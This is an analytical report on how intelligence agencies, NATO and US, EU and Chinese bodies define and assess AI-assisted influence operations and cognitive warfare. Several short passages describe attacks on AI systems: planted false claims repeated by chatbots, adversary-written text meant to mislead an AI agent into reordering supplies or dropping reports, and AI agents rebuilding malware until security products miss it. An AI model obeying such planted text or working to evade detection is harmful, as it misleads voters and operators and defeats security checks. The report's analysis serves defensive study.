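# How Intelligence Agencies Assess AI-Driven Influence Operations Below the Threshold of War

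## What cognitive threats are and who assesses them

A cognitive threat is a hostile effort to change how people perceive events, form beliefs and make decisions. States have mounted such efforts against one another since antiquity, often in peacetime and under a false name. Artificial intelligence can now write the material, help choose the audience and sometimes run parts of the campaign. Intelligence services, military commands and diplomatic services all study these operations, but for different purposes, and their published documents address different questions.

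OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes a modest example. The company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia and whose users were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel, a roster of famous scholars and an index of national "sovereignty" that cast Russia in a favourable light. Of the 36 institute articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration governance, was credited to an Australian professor of food science. The operators had ChatGPT write social media posts about the articles, mostly in English, and told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations'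 *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the listed experts, some of them her colleagues, had never agreed to appear there. Few people saw the posts, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### Four overlapping terms

A campaign like this one takes place in the gray zone, which covers hostile and often deniable state activity above ordinary diplomacy and below open armed conflict. American agencies had no agreed definition until Congress required one by law. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint judgements across US intelligence, then produced the *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) and cleared it with nine agencies and departments, including the CIA, FBI and NSA. The lexicon gives analysts several factors to weigh. A state, or someone acting for it, should be behind the campaign, and the aim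 should be political or strategic. The action should stay below sustained combat, and the actor should knowingly break international norms or exploit their absence. The campaign should also seek material effects or a substantial change in the political status quo. The Burke Institute is a doubtful fit because nobody has shown publicly that a state ordered it or that its operators expected to change very much.

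An influence operation is an organised attempt, often covert, to shift a target audience's beliefs or behaviour. The Council's definition requires neither secrecy nor malice, and ordinary lobbying and diplomacy count as foreign influence. American agencies call the hostile kind "foreign malign influence", which covers only activity that is subversive, undeclared, coercive or criminal. US officials reserve "election interference" for tampering with the technical conduct of a vote. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Brandt described a likely AI-generated video, posted in October 2026, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day. It counts as influence rather than interference because it did not affect voting machines or voter rolls.

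Cognitive warfare is the least settled of the terms, and the intelligence community's 2024 lexicon has no entry for it. Broadly, it means efforts to gain advantage by affecting how people, and in some definitions machines, perceive, reason and decide. Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, distinguishes it by its aim from hybrid warfare, which coordinates several instruments of power, including information. On this view, cognitive warfare can use any instrument, with or without a message, as long as cognition is the target. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *Smoke and mirrors* (2025) treats Russia's violations of Polish, Romanian and Estonian airspace as psychological operations, because both weak and excessive reactions risk inviting more recklessness and deepening public anxiety. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*,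 found that existing definitions differ on whether the term refers to a method, an effect or a level of society, and that the 2026 US defence act requires the Department of War to propose a definition.

The European Union prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), applies the term to a manipulative, intentional and coordinated pattern of behaviour that threatens values, procedures or political processes. EEAS (2026), the service's fourth FIMI threat report, calls this behaviour "mostly non-illegal". The definition does not depend on whether the content is true, so it fits the Burke Institute well. Much of what the institute published was real scholarship that a fact-checker might have passed, and the deception lay in the false bylines and the concealed origin.

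One campaign can therefore fit all four terms, but they don't cover exactly the same activities. Cutting an undersea cable may be a gray zone activity without being an influence operation. A private firm that sells fake news sites to whoever pays can engage in FIMI without state backing, whereas a gray zone campaign by definition involves a state. Cognitive warfare continues after fighting starts. The Council uses "hybrid warfare" only where gray zone activities accompany conventional military operations, a narrower sense than the one common in Brussels.

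### Doctrine, assessment and attribution

Much confusion in public debate comes from mistaking one kind of official document for another. Military commands write doctrine, which sets out how armed forces should fight. NATO's joint doctrine covers psychological operations and information operations, but not cognitive warfare. In October 2025, the European Union Institute for Security Studies described cognitive warfare as an emerging military concept that had yet to become doctrine.

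The Cognitive Warfare Concept comes from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for developing how the alliance will fight, not from an intelligence agency. *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) reports that more than 20 member nations contributed, along with academics and industry, and that the concept will feed into defence planning, war games and the development of new capabilities. The command has to make a case for investment as well as describe a danger. Krewson, the concept's architect, opens her article with the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta in Syria, after which Russian outlets and fake accounts spread doubt about who was responsible and Washington backed away from strikes. She presents the retreat as an effect of the campaign. That may be partly right, but the sequence of events does not prove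 it, and an intelligence analyst making the same claim would have to weigh the other reasons for American hesitation and state a level of confidence. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a research report from the alliance's Chief Scientist, is even further from an official finding, as it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of NATO or any government.

Threat assessments describe what adversaries can do and may do next. Intelligence services write most of them. *Conflict in the Gray Zone*, issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the agencies' joint view on a question. It looks ahead to 2030. In the lexicon published alongside it, the National Intelligence Council judges that gray zone campaigns are likely to increase and become a dominant feature of great power competition. This forecast covers a class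 of behaviour and can't be used as proof about any single incident. Diplomatic services write assessments too. The European External Action Service (EEAS) counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) in 2025, involving some 10,500 channels, and used the patterns to identify the elections most exposed in 2026. Its report also recommends sanctions, law enforcement and regulation to deter attackers, whereas an intelligence service would normally leave such recommendations to policymakers.

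An attribution statement names who did a particular thing. The Council's definition of attribution covers both the internal investigation and the public or private messaging that follows. Governments are no longer the only ones making attributions. Graphika, a network analysis company, tied the Talarico video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a record of staged whistleblower videos. AI companies now publish attributions with confidence levels, as intelligence services do. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, linked one covert network to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, and judged with only low confidence that a surveillance operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

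The three kinds of document draw on one another, sometimes heavily. The EEAS attributed 29% of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left the rest unattributed. Its overall assessment of the two countries therefore rests on about a third of the cases, and on its view that covert networks aligned with their aims are responsible for more of them.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states who may attack, why, with what abilities, by what route and with what result. Separating these parts is useful because the evidence is rarely equally strong for each. Here is the Burke Institute campaign in those terms, based on OpenAI's account.

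| Part | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Accounts very likely based in Russia | Any link to a state body; the role of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute |
| Intent | Praise Russia, denigrate Western countries, hide the source | Who set the aim, and what change they hoped for |
| Capability | AI-written posts, copied research, a dozen Telegram channels with AI-made logos | Budget, staff, other AI tools |
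| Route | Borrowed academic prestige, then posts and replies on five platforms | Whether the operators planned to sell the index to journalists or officials |
| Result | Low views, some followers | Whether anyone changed their mind |

Intent is the hardest part to judge from outside. The Council argues that intelligence gives unique insight into intent because so much gray zone activity is covert. It also warns that Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian leaders regard some of this conduct as routine statecraft, and that leaders in Beijing and Moscow often think they are copying or countering the United States. An analyst who assumes that these leaders share the Western idea of a gray zone, and know when they are approaching its limit, may misjudge what would deter them.

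The time frame also complicates the judgement. Rushing and colleagues divide an attacker's objectives into acute ones, which play out over minutes to days, such as delaying a commander's decision, and chronic ones, which build over weeks to years, such as wearing down trust in institutions. They recommend that analysts specify the target population, the time window and the decision at stake, and count the attacker's costs. The Burke Institute failed by the acute measure. OpenAI nonetheless thought the infrastructure mattered more than the audience, since a credible-looking institute is an asset its owners could use later. That is reasonable, but without a stated time limit, no lack of results could refute it.

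AI most directly affects capability, by letting campaigns produce more text in more languages for less money. It can also change the route. In the Talarico case, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the false accusation to people who asked about it, which gave the story a channel its makers may not have planned. Neither change shows whether a campaign worked. Reach, the number of real people who saw the content, differs from effect, the change in belief or behaviour it caused. Rushing and colleagues make this point about exposure data in general. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) makes it about AI, by arguing that generative tools can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns while it remains unclear whether those campaigns change public opinion.

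### Three degrees of AI use

Saying that a campaign "used AI" conveys very little. According to Brandt's summary of the Burke Institute affair, ChatGPT helped build the whole institute, including its papers and index. OpenAI describes a narrower role, in which its models wrote promotional posts and made some logos but did not generate the articles or country reports on the site. A simple scale helps to distinguish such descriptions.

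At the lowest step, people choose the target and the message, and AI drafts the wording. The Burke Institute is one example. Another is a Kenyan operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which one person gave Claude topics, talking points and hashtags and had it write batches of 50 posts meant to pass for grassroots opinion.

At the middle step, AI does most of the work under human supervision. The closest match among Anthropic's cases is a network whose operators the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, had it study some 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved material. A Bangladeshi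 operation is harder to classify. One man used a script that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts, and a second script queued the finished videos on YouTube months ahead. Anthropic describes this as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight, but most of the autonomy came from ordinary scheduling software, and the model filled in a template.

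At the highest step, AI agents pursue a goal by choosing and taking their own actions over many steps, without a person approving each one. An agent might pick an audience, try a message, read the response and change course. People can still set the goal and check the results, so this step requires less autonomy than the top level of the five-level scale reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which runs from tool to fully autonomous agent. The compendium treats that top level as not yet in operation. Several agents that coordinate and adapt to feedback form an AI swarm.

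In all nine of the influence cases that Anthropic published in September, people set the topics, wrote the scripts or approved the output, so none clearly reaches the highest step. However, a hostile group has already used the technique on malware. The same report describes how AI agents working for an espionage group that Anthropic ties to Russia checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then kept rebuilding it until it went undetected. Success at this does not guarantee success at persuasion, where feedback is slower and noisier than a virus scanner's.

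### What public sources cannot show

The agencies with the best view of these operations publish the least about them. According to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, was making only her second set of public remarks in the post when she told a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026 that Russia was escalating operations in Europe and that the peril from AI was real. In the United States, ODNI released the key judgements of its gray zone estimate and kept the rest classified, so outsiders can read the conclusions but not the underlying reporting or any dissents. Judgements about intent and attribution are the hardest for outsiders to check, because analysts depend most on secret collection for those parts of a threat model. Governments also choose what to release, and the Council mentions the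 growing use of intelligence in diplomatic and public messaging.

Open sources also have gaps. The EEAS calls its data a selective, time-bound sample that does not cover all regions or languages. Its finding that one in four incidents in 2025 involved AI tools therefore applies only to the incidents it examined, not to the world as a whole. The EEAS (2026) likewise says that its separate paper on its own countermeasures gives highlights and is not complete. AI companies see a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, but only on their own systems. Anthropic states that it loses visibility once an operation goes live, and neither it nor OpenAI can watch an operator who runs a freely downloadable model on private machines. *IO Factory* (2026), a study that simulates AI-run campaigns, notes that academic researchers often lack data on how accounts on several platforms work together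 over time.

Outsiders can see whether an agency has published an assessment of a threat, but not whether it has made one. If a public assessment never mentions AI agents that run persuasion campaigns, the agency may have overlooked them, judged them unimportant, or covered them in a classified annex. The omission does not show which, and it does not justify assuming that a thorough secret study exists.

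## How NATO, Britain and the United States define cognitive warfare

NATO has an approved definition of cognitive warfare. The US Congress asked the Pentagon for one by 31 March 2026, but none has been made public. British defence scientists have written about the idea, but that does not amount to the government adopting it. The wording matters to intelligence analysts because it determines which events they include in an assessment.

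### From research topic to NATO concept

Giordano (2026), who worked on NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare from 2018, writes in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* that they already treated the subject as more than "PSYOPS with better tools". PSYOPS are psychological operations, which militaries have long used to persuade chosen audiences. In 2020 the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation suggested that the alliance recognise a "Human Domain" alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. François du Cluzel, the French analyst behind the hub's report, thought cognitive warfare might never end because nobody could sign a treaty or surrender, according to *Invisible by design*, a ComplexDiscovery article for legal and information professionals that quotes him.

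NATO has not accepted cognition as a sixth domain of warfare. Its scientists describe it as a dimension that cuts across the five existing domains. The question is also unsettled outside NATO. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) reports no agreement that a cognitive domain exists and no common understanding of cognitive warfare.

NATO's 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept, a long-term plan for how the alliance should fight, took up the subject as "cognitive superiority" and made it one of five priorities. France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare in June 2021, and in 2022 the alliance's science board declared the subject a strategic research challenge, led by Norway. A team from seven allied countries and Allied Command Transformation then concluded that the attacker's goal is to change or impair human decisions by exploiting "facets of cognition".

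The team drew its findings as a house with the attacker's goal as the roof. The four layers of knowledge below it cover how people make sense of a situation, what effects an attacker can produce, how attackers operate and which technologies help them. The layers rest on three pillars: neuroscience, behavioural science, and the study of societies and cultures. The diagram follows the attacker's planning when read from the roof down and the defender's when read from the ground up.

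Allied Command Transformation produced an exploratory concept in 2023 and developed it further at the request of the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body. The alliance's two strategic commands jointly produced the resulting Cognitive Warfare Concept of 2025. In *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Tanna Krewson, the Concept's architect, and Peter Clarke, who helped write NATO's strategic communications doctrine, describe it as recently approved. They add that NATO's doctrine on psychological operations has become the first in its family to cite the Concept by name. This is a small step into NATO doctrine, which did not yet include cognitive warfare in October 2025.

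The Chief Scientist's report covers both the Concept and NATO's research on cognitive warfare. By April 2025, NATO's science organisation had begun or planned 20 studies on the subject, drawing on more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. It has cleared six of the studies for public release, so outsiders can read NATO's summary but not most of the underlying research.

In November 2026, Bentivoglio (2026), in *Guerra cognitiva, il nuovo rapporto Nato sulle minacce alla capacità decisionale*, presented this report to Italian readers as a new NATO report. It is the 2025 text, not a second edition. Bentivoglio links to the science organisation's own copy, and his summary matches it. The organisation's publication record shows that it posted the file on 19 December 2025, and Giordano reviewed it on 6 January 2026. The November coverage is therefore not evidence that NATO has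 revised its view.

### The fight for cognitive superiority

The Concept defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". It describes this fight as deliberate, synchronised military and non-military activities that aim to gain, maintain and protect a cognitive advantage. These take place throughout the "continuum of competition", NATO's phrase for the range from peacetime rivalry to open war. The definition therefore extends well beyond the gray zone, and it does not require an attacker to act covertly or to lie.

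The Capstone Concept describes cognitive superiority largely as commanders knowing the environment and potential adversaries well enough to anticipate, think, decide and act. A headquarters could improve at all of this by training its analysts and buying better sensors, even if no adversary were trying to deceive anyone. Read literally, the definition covers a good deal of ordinary intelligence work.

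Krewson and Clarke insist that cognitive warfare is the fight itself, not something a state does. They point out that a torpedo is an instrument of submarine warfare, and nobody uses the two terms interchangeably. 360isr disputes this in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, citing the 2023 exploratory concept to show that Allied Command Transformation has itself defined cognitive warfare by the word "activities". The 2025 wording allows both readings, since it names a fight and then says the contest consists of activities.

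Whether cognitive warfare means an operation or a contest affects intelligence work. An analyst can attribute an operation to a particular service and state a level of confidence. If cognitive warfare is the contest, it can't be attributed to anyone. The phrase "Russia conducted cognitive warfare against Estonia" then has no clear meaning, and the assessment has to name the specific acts instead, which would probably be an improvement.

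Krewson and Clarke distinguish the related terms with one imagined campaign, all of which takes place during combat. A force wants enemy soldiers to believe that their commanders have abandoned them, so it combines heavy bombardment with leaflets, broadcasts and posts. The messages are propaganda. Psychological operations are the capability that writes and delivers them. Information operations are the staff function that decides the effect is worth pursuing and coordinates everything else to support it, including the bombing, which is meant to make the abandonment feel real. Strategic communications is the doctrine that governs whether the force should do any of this.

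Krewson distinguishes cognitive from hybrid warfare by its aim. In a hypothetical example from her article with Clarke, hackers, proxies and economic pressure together disable an energy network. The term "hybrid" describes this combination of methods, but not whether the attacker wanted to disable the network or to make people lose confidence in a government that could not keep the power on.

NATO's scientists distinguish cognitive warfare from psychological operations somewhat differently. Psychological operations have approved audiences and specific objectives, but in the Chief Scientist's report, cognitive warfare need not target a specific audience, and the attacker need not know how behaviour will change. It is not solely military, and it often aims to create chaos below the threshold of armed conflict. That may describe some Russian activity well. But when a campaign has no chosen audience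 or intended outcome, the usual means of judging its success are unavailable, so an assessment that adopts this part of the definition needs its own test of failure.

### Machines as targets

Krewson's article on the Concept describes the target as "both human and machine cognition". The main illustration in the Chief Scientist's report also shows attacks on artificial cognition, alongside attacks on soldiers and civilians. According to its caption, modern technologies often replace human thinking. Neither source describes what an attack on machine cognition would look like.

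In the Texas case from October 2026, chatbots repeated a false accusation against a Senate candidate. An attacker could plant such material deliberately to mislead voters through a chatbot. The research team's definition covers this because it refers to human decisions, and a person reads the chatbot's answer.

The concept fits less well when an adversary deceives an AI agent rather than a person. The agent might reorder military supplies, or drop certain reports from an analyst's queue, after reading text that the adversary wrote for it. Krewson's wording includes that case, but the team's goal includes it only if a human decision eventually suffers. In 2026 Krewson and Clarke proposed that cyber staff handle operations that act on machines, and that information operations staff handle those that use the same networks to reach people. This division works for a hacked server, but a deceived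 AI agent is harder to assign because the attacker has not broken into a system or persuaded a person. American proposals mostly avoid the problem by limiting the target to human minds.

### Britain

The British text that NATO's scientists rely on is *The Cognitive Warfare concept: A short introduction* (2023), a technical report by Cowles and Verrall for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The Chief Scientist's report cites it for the observation that the literature contains various definitions, and for a list of influence-related tools that attackers can use, from psychological operations to media work and deterrence messaging. British defence scientists have worked with the term since at least 2023, but the laboratory's report does not bind ministers or commanders, so it would be a mistake to cite it as Britain's definition.

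NATO's vocabulary probably matters more in practice, because British forces generally adopt NATO joint doctrine unless they have a national reason to depart from it. British planners can therefore work from settled NATO definitions of psychological operations, information operations and strategic communications, but for cognitive warfare they so far have only a new reference to the Cognitive Warfare Concept. They can do most of the work that Krewson and Clarke describe without using the term "cognitive warfare".

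Krewson and Clarke name the British Army's 77th Brigade and the US Army's psychological operations group at Fort Bragg as places with real expertise in this work. They complain that these are national investments. NATO has no training route or career path of its own for such specialists, so it relies on the expertise its members have built at home. Even with an agreed definition, member nations have yet to commit to most of the strategic communications capabilities that NATO's defence planners have asked for.

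### The definition Congress asked for

American doctrine already has terms for much of what NATO describes. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), by the Air Force doctoral researcher Bonnie Rushing and colleagues, explains how they relate. Doctrine divides the information environment into physical, informational and cognitive dimensions. Information operations coordinate various capabilities. Psychological operations, also known as military information support operations, seek to change what a target audience thinks and does. Cyber operations target networks. Influence activities include public diplomacy and deterrence signalling. The article criticizes the military for concentrating in practice on the informational dimension, where it can count messages and platforms and measure reach.

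In a report on its version of the 2026 defence bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee found "ambiguities and challenges" in core definitions and saw an urgent need for a coherent understanding of cognitive warfare, according to a news story reposted by Station HYPO. The committee wanted the Pentagon to define the term, relate it to existing doctrine, identify the responsible organisations and assess the value of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

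Accounts differ on the legal status of this order. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* describes it as a provision of the defence act. Rushing and colleagues cite the committee's report, which accompanied an earlier Senate bill in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. President Trump signed the final act on 18 December. Instructions in a committee report are not legally binding, although departments usually follow them.

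The deadline passed without a public definition. Robert Green, an independent researcher, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* on 9 September 2026 that the 2026 National Defense Strategy had not provided one either. The Pentagon may have sent Congress a report that neither has released. Officials have used the term in the meantime, including a senior defence official, cited by Green, who accused China and Iran of practising cognitive warfare on whole populations. That claim is hard to assess while the department has not published what the term includes.

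Rushing and colleagues define cognitive warfare as a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making, in which each side seeks an advantage by shaping or disrupting perception, interpretation, judgement and action. They build on the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's account of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can interfere at any point in the cycle. False reports affect what a commander observes, and a flood of contradictory reports may succeed by delaying the decision, even if the commander believes none of them.

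Green thinks this definition identifies the purpose of cognitive warfare but not how it works. He would add that it stays below the threshold of war and works by profiling personal data, which lets an attacker send each person a different message. His definition counts the theft of medical records or voter rolls as part of the campaign, because it prepares for targeting. It also leaves out a great deal, including fake news sites that show every visitor the same story, which involve no profiling and are among the most common tools in use.

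How cognitive warfare is defined also affects who is responsible for it. Green says a definition based on messages gives the work to the military's influence specialists, while his own would also involve the agencies that regulate data transfers, foreign investment and children's privacy. Rushing and colleagues want a lead body to evaluate cognitive warfare across intelligence, operations, cyber and communications, because no organisation is now responsible for all of it. An amendment for the 2027 defence bill, listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, would instead replace "Military information support operations" with "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare" in the legal list of special operations activities.

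That amendment would place cognitive warfare beside psychological operations in law before anyone had publicly explained the difference. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article doubts that they differ much. It argues that psychological operations have always targeted an adversary's decisions, and that in conventional war they look almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare. Rushing and colleagues argue that psychological operations are different because they usually run in one direction, from sender to audience, and practitioners judge them by changes in attitude or behaviour. That difference lies mostly in how planners model and evaluate the work, and the military could adopt the better measures without a new term. Congress remains interested, and a Senate version of the 2027 bill, as listed by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, includes a section calling for a report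 on emerging technology and cognitive warfare.

### Conceptual stretching

Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, argued in 2024 that NATO's concept of cognitive warfare suffers from "conceptual stretching", political scientists' phrase for extending a term to so many cases that it no longer distinguishes them from anything else. In ComplexDiscovery's summary of their argument, cognitive warfare is hard to distinguish from hybrid threats, foreign information manipulation and traditional information warfare, which makes it difficult for researchers to study empirically.

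Deppe and Schaal examined the exploratory concept, so the approved version could have addressed their criticism, but it doesn't appear to be narrower. It still covers any instrument and so defines cognitive warfare only by the attacker's aim.

Vandier (2025), the admiral who heads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, cites studies estimating that Russia spends up to two billion dollars a year on cognitive warfare operations. The total would be much larger if it included sabotage or airspace violations meant to frighten a population than if it covered only propaganda and fake accounts. Including them would also require deciding how much of a military expense, such as an air force's fuel, to count as cognitive warfare. Without a stated boundary on what counts, the figure can't be compared with other estimates.

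Krewson's main example has the same problem. She treats the insurgency in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province between 2019 and 2021 as a cognitive warfare campaign. Fighters aligned with Islamic State circulated graphic footage and false claims of captured territory to make residents leave towns before attacks. They also assassinated local leaders and struck energy infrastructure. By 2020 more than 400,000 people had fled, many of them, she writes, because of online rumours rather than battlefield threats. But people who fled a group known for killing civilians were not obviously manipulated, and it would take careful interviews to establish how many left because of rumours rather than violence. The source she cites for the propaganda campaign is an article from 2015, four years before the campaign began.

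There are three replies to the charge of stretching, and they pull in different directions.

Krewson and Clarke use the attacker's intent to decide what counts as cognitive warfare. If a commander destroys a bridge to cut a supply route, people nearby may lose faith in their government, but that is a by-product. If the commander picks the bridge because of what its loss will mean to those people, the same strike is part of cognitive warfare. This distinction is clear, but intent is the part of a threat model that outsiders can judge least well. An intelligence service with access to the attacker's planning could apply the test, but a university researcher generally could not, so the reply does not resolve Deppe and Schaal's practical complaint.

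A 2026 paper from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, written by two researchers from Ukrainian institutions and one from the centre, defines cognitive warfare by its target. According to ComplexDiscovery, the paper cites Deppe and Schaal and identifies five things that hold an institution together: shared standards of truth, a ranking of values, a sense of who belongs, trust in leaders and procedures, and a common picture of the future. In the paper's account, cognitive warfare attacks these, and damage to one can spread to the others until the institution's parts still function but no longer act together. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a company whose finance and product teams both deliver their reports on time but no longer agree on what counts as success.

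The model gives researchers something definite to look for, but it also treats such attacks as invisible by nature, because people experience the new doubts and values as their own. An analyst who accepts this has no obvious way to tell a successful attack from citizens changing their minds for good reasons. The paper acknowledges that it has no indicators yet, and it draws on existing literature rather than field study.

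Rushing and colleagues come closest to an answer that others can test. They would measure how long decisions take, how often leaders reverse them, how far interpretations diverge and how quickly an organisation recovers, all of which somebody with access to a government's records could check. So far, the full method has been applied only to a fictional country called Norland. For real cases in the Baltic states and Taiwan, they report delayed government responses but not how long the delays were. Their firmest numbers for these cases are counts of fake accounts and pieces of disinformation, the kind of exposure measures they criticise others for using.

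### How much of thinking is logical

The case for the Concept also rests on a claim in Krewson's 2025 article that logical reasoning drives "only 2–15%" of human thinking, while emotions, instincts and unconscious processes influence the remaining 85–90%. She acknowledges that people debate these figures. The ranges do not add up, since 2% for logic would leave 98%.

Her notes cite *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a 2013 article by Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich on dual-process theories, but give no page numbers for the figures. Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. They do not specify what share of a person's thinking is of each kind, which would require a unit of thought and a way to count it. Evans and Stanovich also warn against assuming that quick thinking is wrong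 and slow thinking right. An experienced driver brakes without deliberating and is usually correct.

The percentages also wrongly imply that every thought is either logical or emotional. A voter who is angry about a factory closure may still reason carefully about whom to blame. Evidence that emotion influenced the vote would not show that the voter failed to reason, much less that a foreign campaign could have steered the vote.

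The Concept could make its case without the number, using only the modest claim that people often judge quickly and that skilled messengers can sometimes take advantage of this. Readers might infer from the number that 85% or more of thinking is open to emotional engineering. Almost any exposure to hostile content would then look dangerous, and an analyst might skip the question of whether a campaign had worked. Krewson and Clarke are more careful in their 2026 article, where they acknowledge that the empirical record for influence operations is thin. They argue for a more active NATO because it would make adversaries' work harder and more expensive, not because it would change minds at scale.

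### One poisoning, five counts

The 2018 Salisbury poisoning shows what these definitions mean in practice. In March of that year someone used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Russia responded with dozens of incompatible explanations, including that the agent came from Britain's own laboratory at Porton Down, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. Krewson and Clarke argue that Moscow only needed people to conclude that the truth was unknowable, not to believe a particular story. Theresa May's government publicly blamed Russia, and within weeks almost 30 countries had expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers.

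Five analysts, each using a different definition, would record this differently.

| Definition | What the analyst looks for | What goes into the count |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological operations | Changed attitudes or behaviour in a chosen audience | People who came to doubt Russian responsibility, if a survey can find them |
| FIMI, the EU's term | Manipulative, coordinated behaviour | The false explanations and the channels that spread them together, but not the poisoning |
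| NATO's Concept, as Krewson and Clarke read it | Acts whose main purpose includes affecting how people think | The explanations, plus the poisoning if its purpose was to frighten other defectors |
| The proposal by Rushing and colleagues | Worse or slower decisions | Very little, since the allies acted within weeks |
| Green's proposal | Influence guided by profiles of personal data | Nothing, unless evidence of profiling turns up |

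The number of cases that count as cognitive warfare ranges from zero to several dozen, depending on the definition. The cases also vary in seriousness, because only NATO's Concept could count both a chemical attack and a television rumour. An agency that used Green's wording one year and NATO's the next would report a surge in cognitive warfare even if Russia had done nothing new.

The European Union's approach is the most workable of the five for routine counting, since outsiders can often observe coordination and deception without knowing the attacker's aim. However, it does not show whether an operation worked. The test that Rushing and colleagues propose addresses that directly, but it can mislead when other causes affect the speed of a decision. Krewson and Clarke compare Salisbury with the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, after which Britain took nearly a decade to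 release its intelligence and no coalition formed. They attribute the difference to Britain's choice to take the initiative after Salisbury. But Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had also made allied governments far readier to punish Moscow, so an analyst who scored the earlier delay as a Russian success would credit a disinformation campaign with the effects of ordinary diplomacy.

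## What Chinese military writing says about the cognitive domain

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has had formal rules for influencing an opponent's opinions and morale since 2003. PLA officers also write about a newer idea, the "cognitive domain", but by early 2024 no authoritative PLA text had defined it. Foreign commentators often call both the rules and the newer idea Chinese doctrine, which makes Beijing's plans look more settled than the published record suggests.

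### The three warfares

In late 2003 the Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission issued regulations on the PLA's political work. According to *The Three Warfares*, a study of China's political warfare, the regulations gave the General Political Department three new offensive tasks in wartime. Public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare aims to weaken an enemy's will to fight, and legal warfare uses legal arguments to justify China's actions and restrict an opponent's. The Global Taiwan Institute's *The Implications of the Three Warfares for Taiwan* (2016) reports that the PLA has also applied this framework in peacetime to Taiwan, the United States and other countries.

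No other published Chinese text on influence has as much authority as these regulations, because the Party's leaders issued them and they assign work to a particular department. Textbooks explain the work to officers but are not orders. The Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* introduced *huayuquan*, or "discursive power", which a military gains by using all three warfares together, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. A year later the PLA's National Defense University issued a teaching text on the three warfares, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA's Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* describes as covering missions, history, principles and tactics.

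### Cognitive domain operations

Since the late 2010s, PLA authors have increasingly used "cognitive domain operations" as their main concept for online influence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) described it to a US congressional commission, in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, as an apparent update of the three warfares for the age of AI. Its supporters divide war into physical, information and cognitive domains. They reason that wars end when one side decides to give up, so an army that can cause that decision directly will need to destroy less.

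The stated goal is *zhinaoquan*, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations* translates as "mind superiority", by analogy with air or sea superiority. PLA authors write of reading, controlling, imitating and strengthening the brain. Reading means working out how other people think, imitating means designing better computers based on the brain, and strengthening means improving one's own soldiers' thinking. Only controlling the brain is directly about changing an opponent's behaviour, and it includes non-lethal energy weapons as well as propaganda. The concept is therefore much wider than influence operations.

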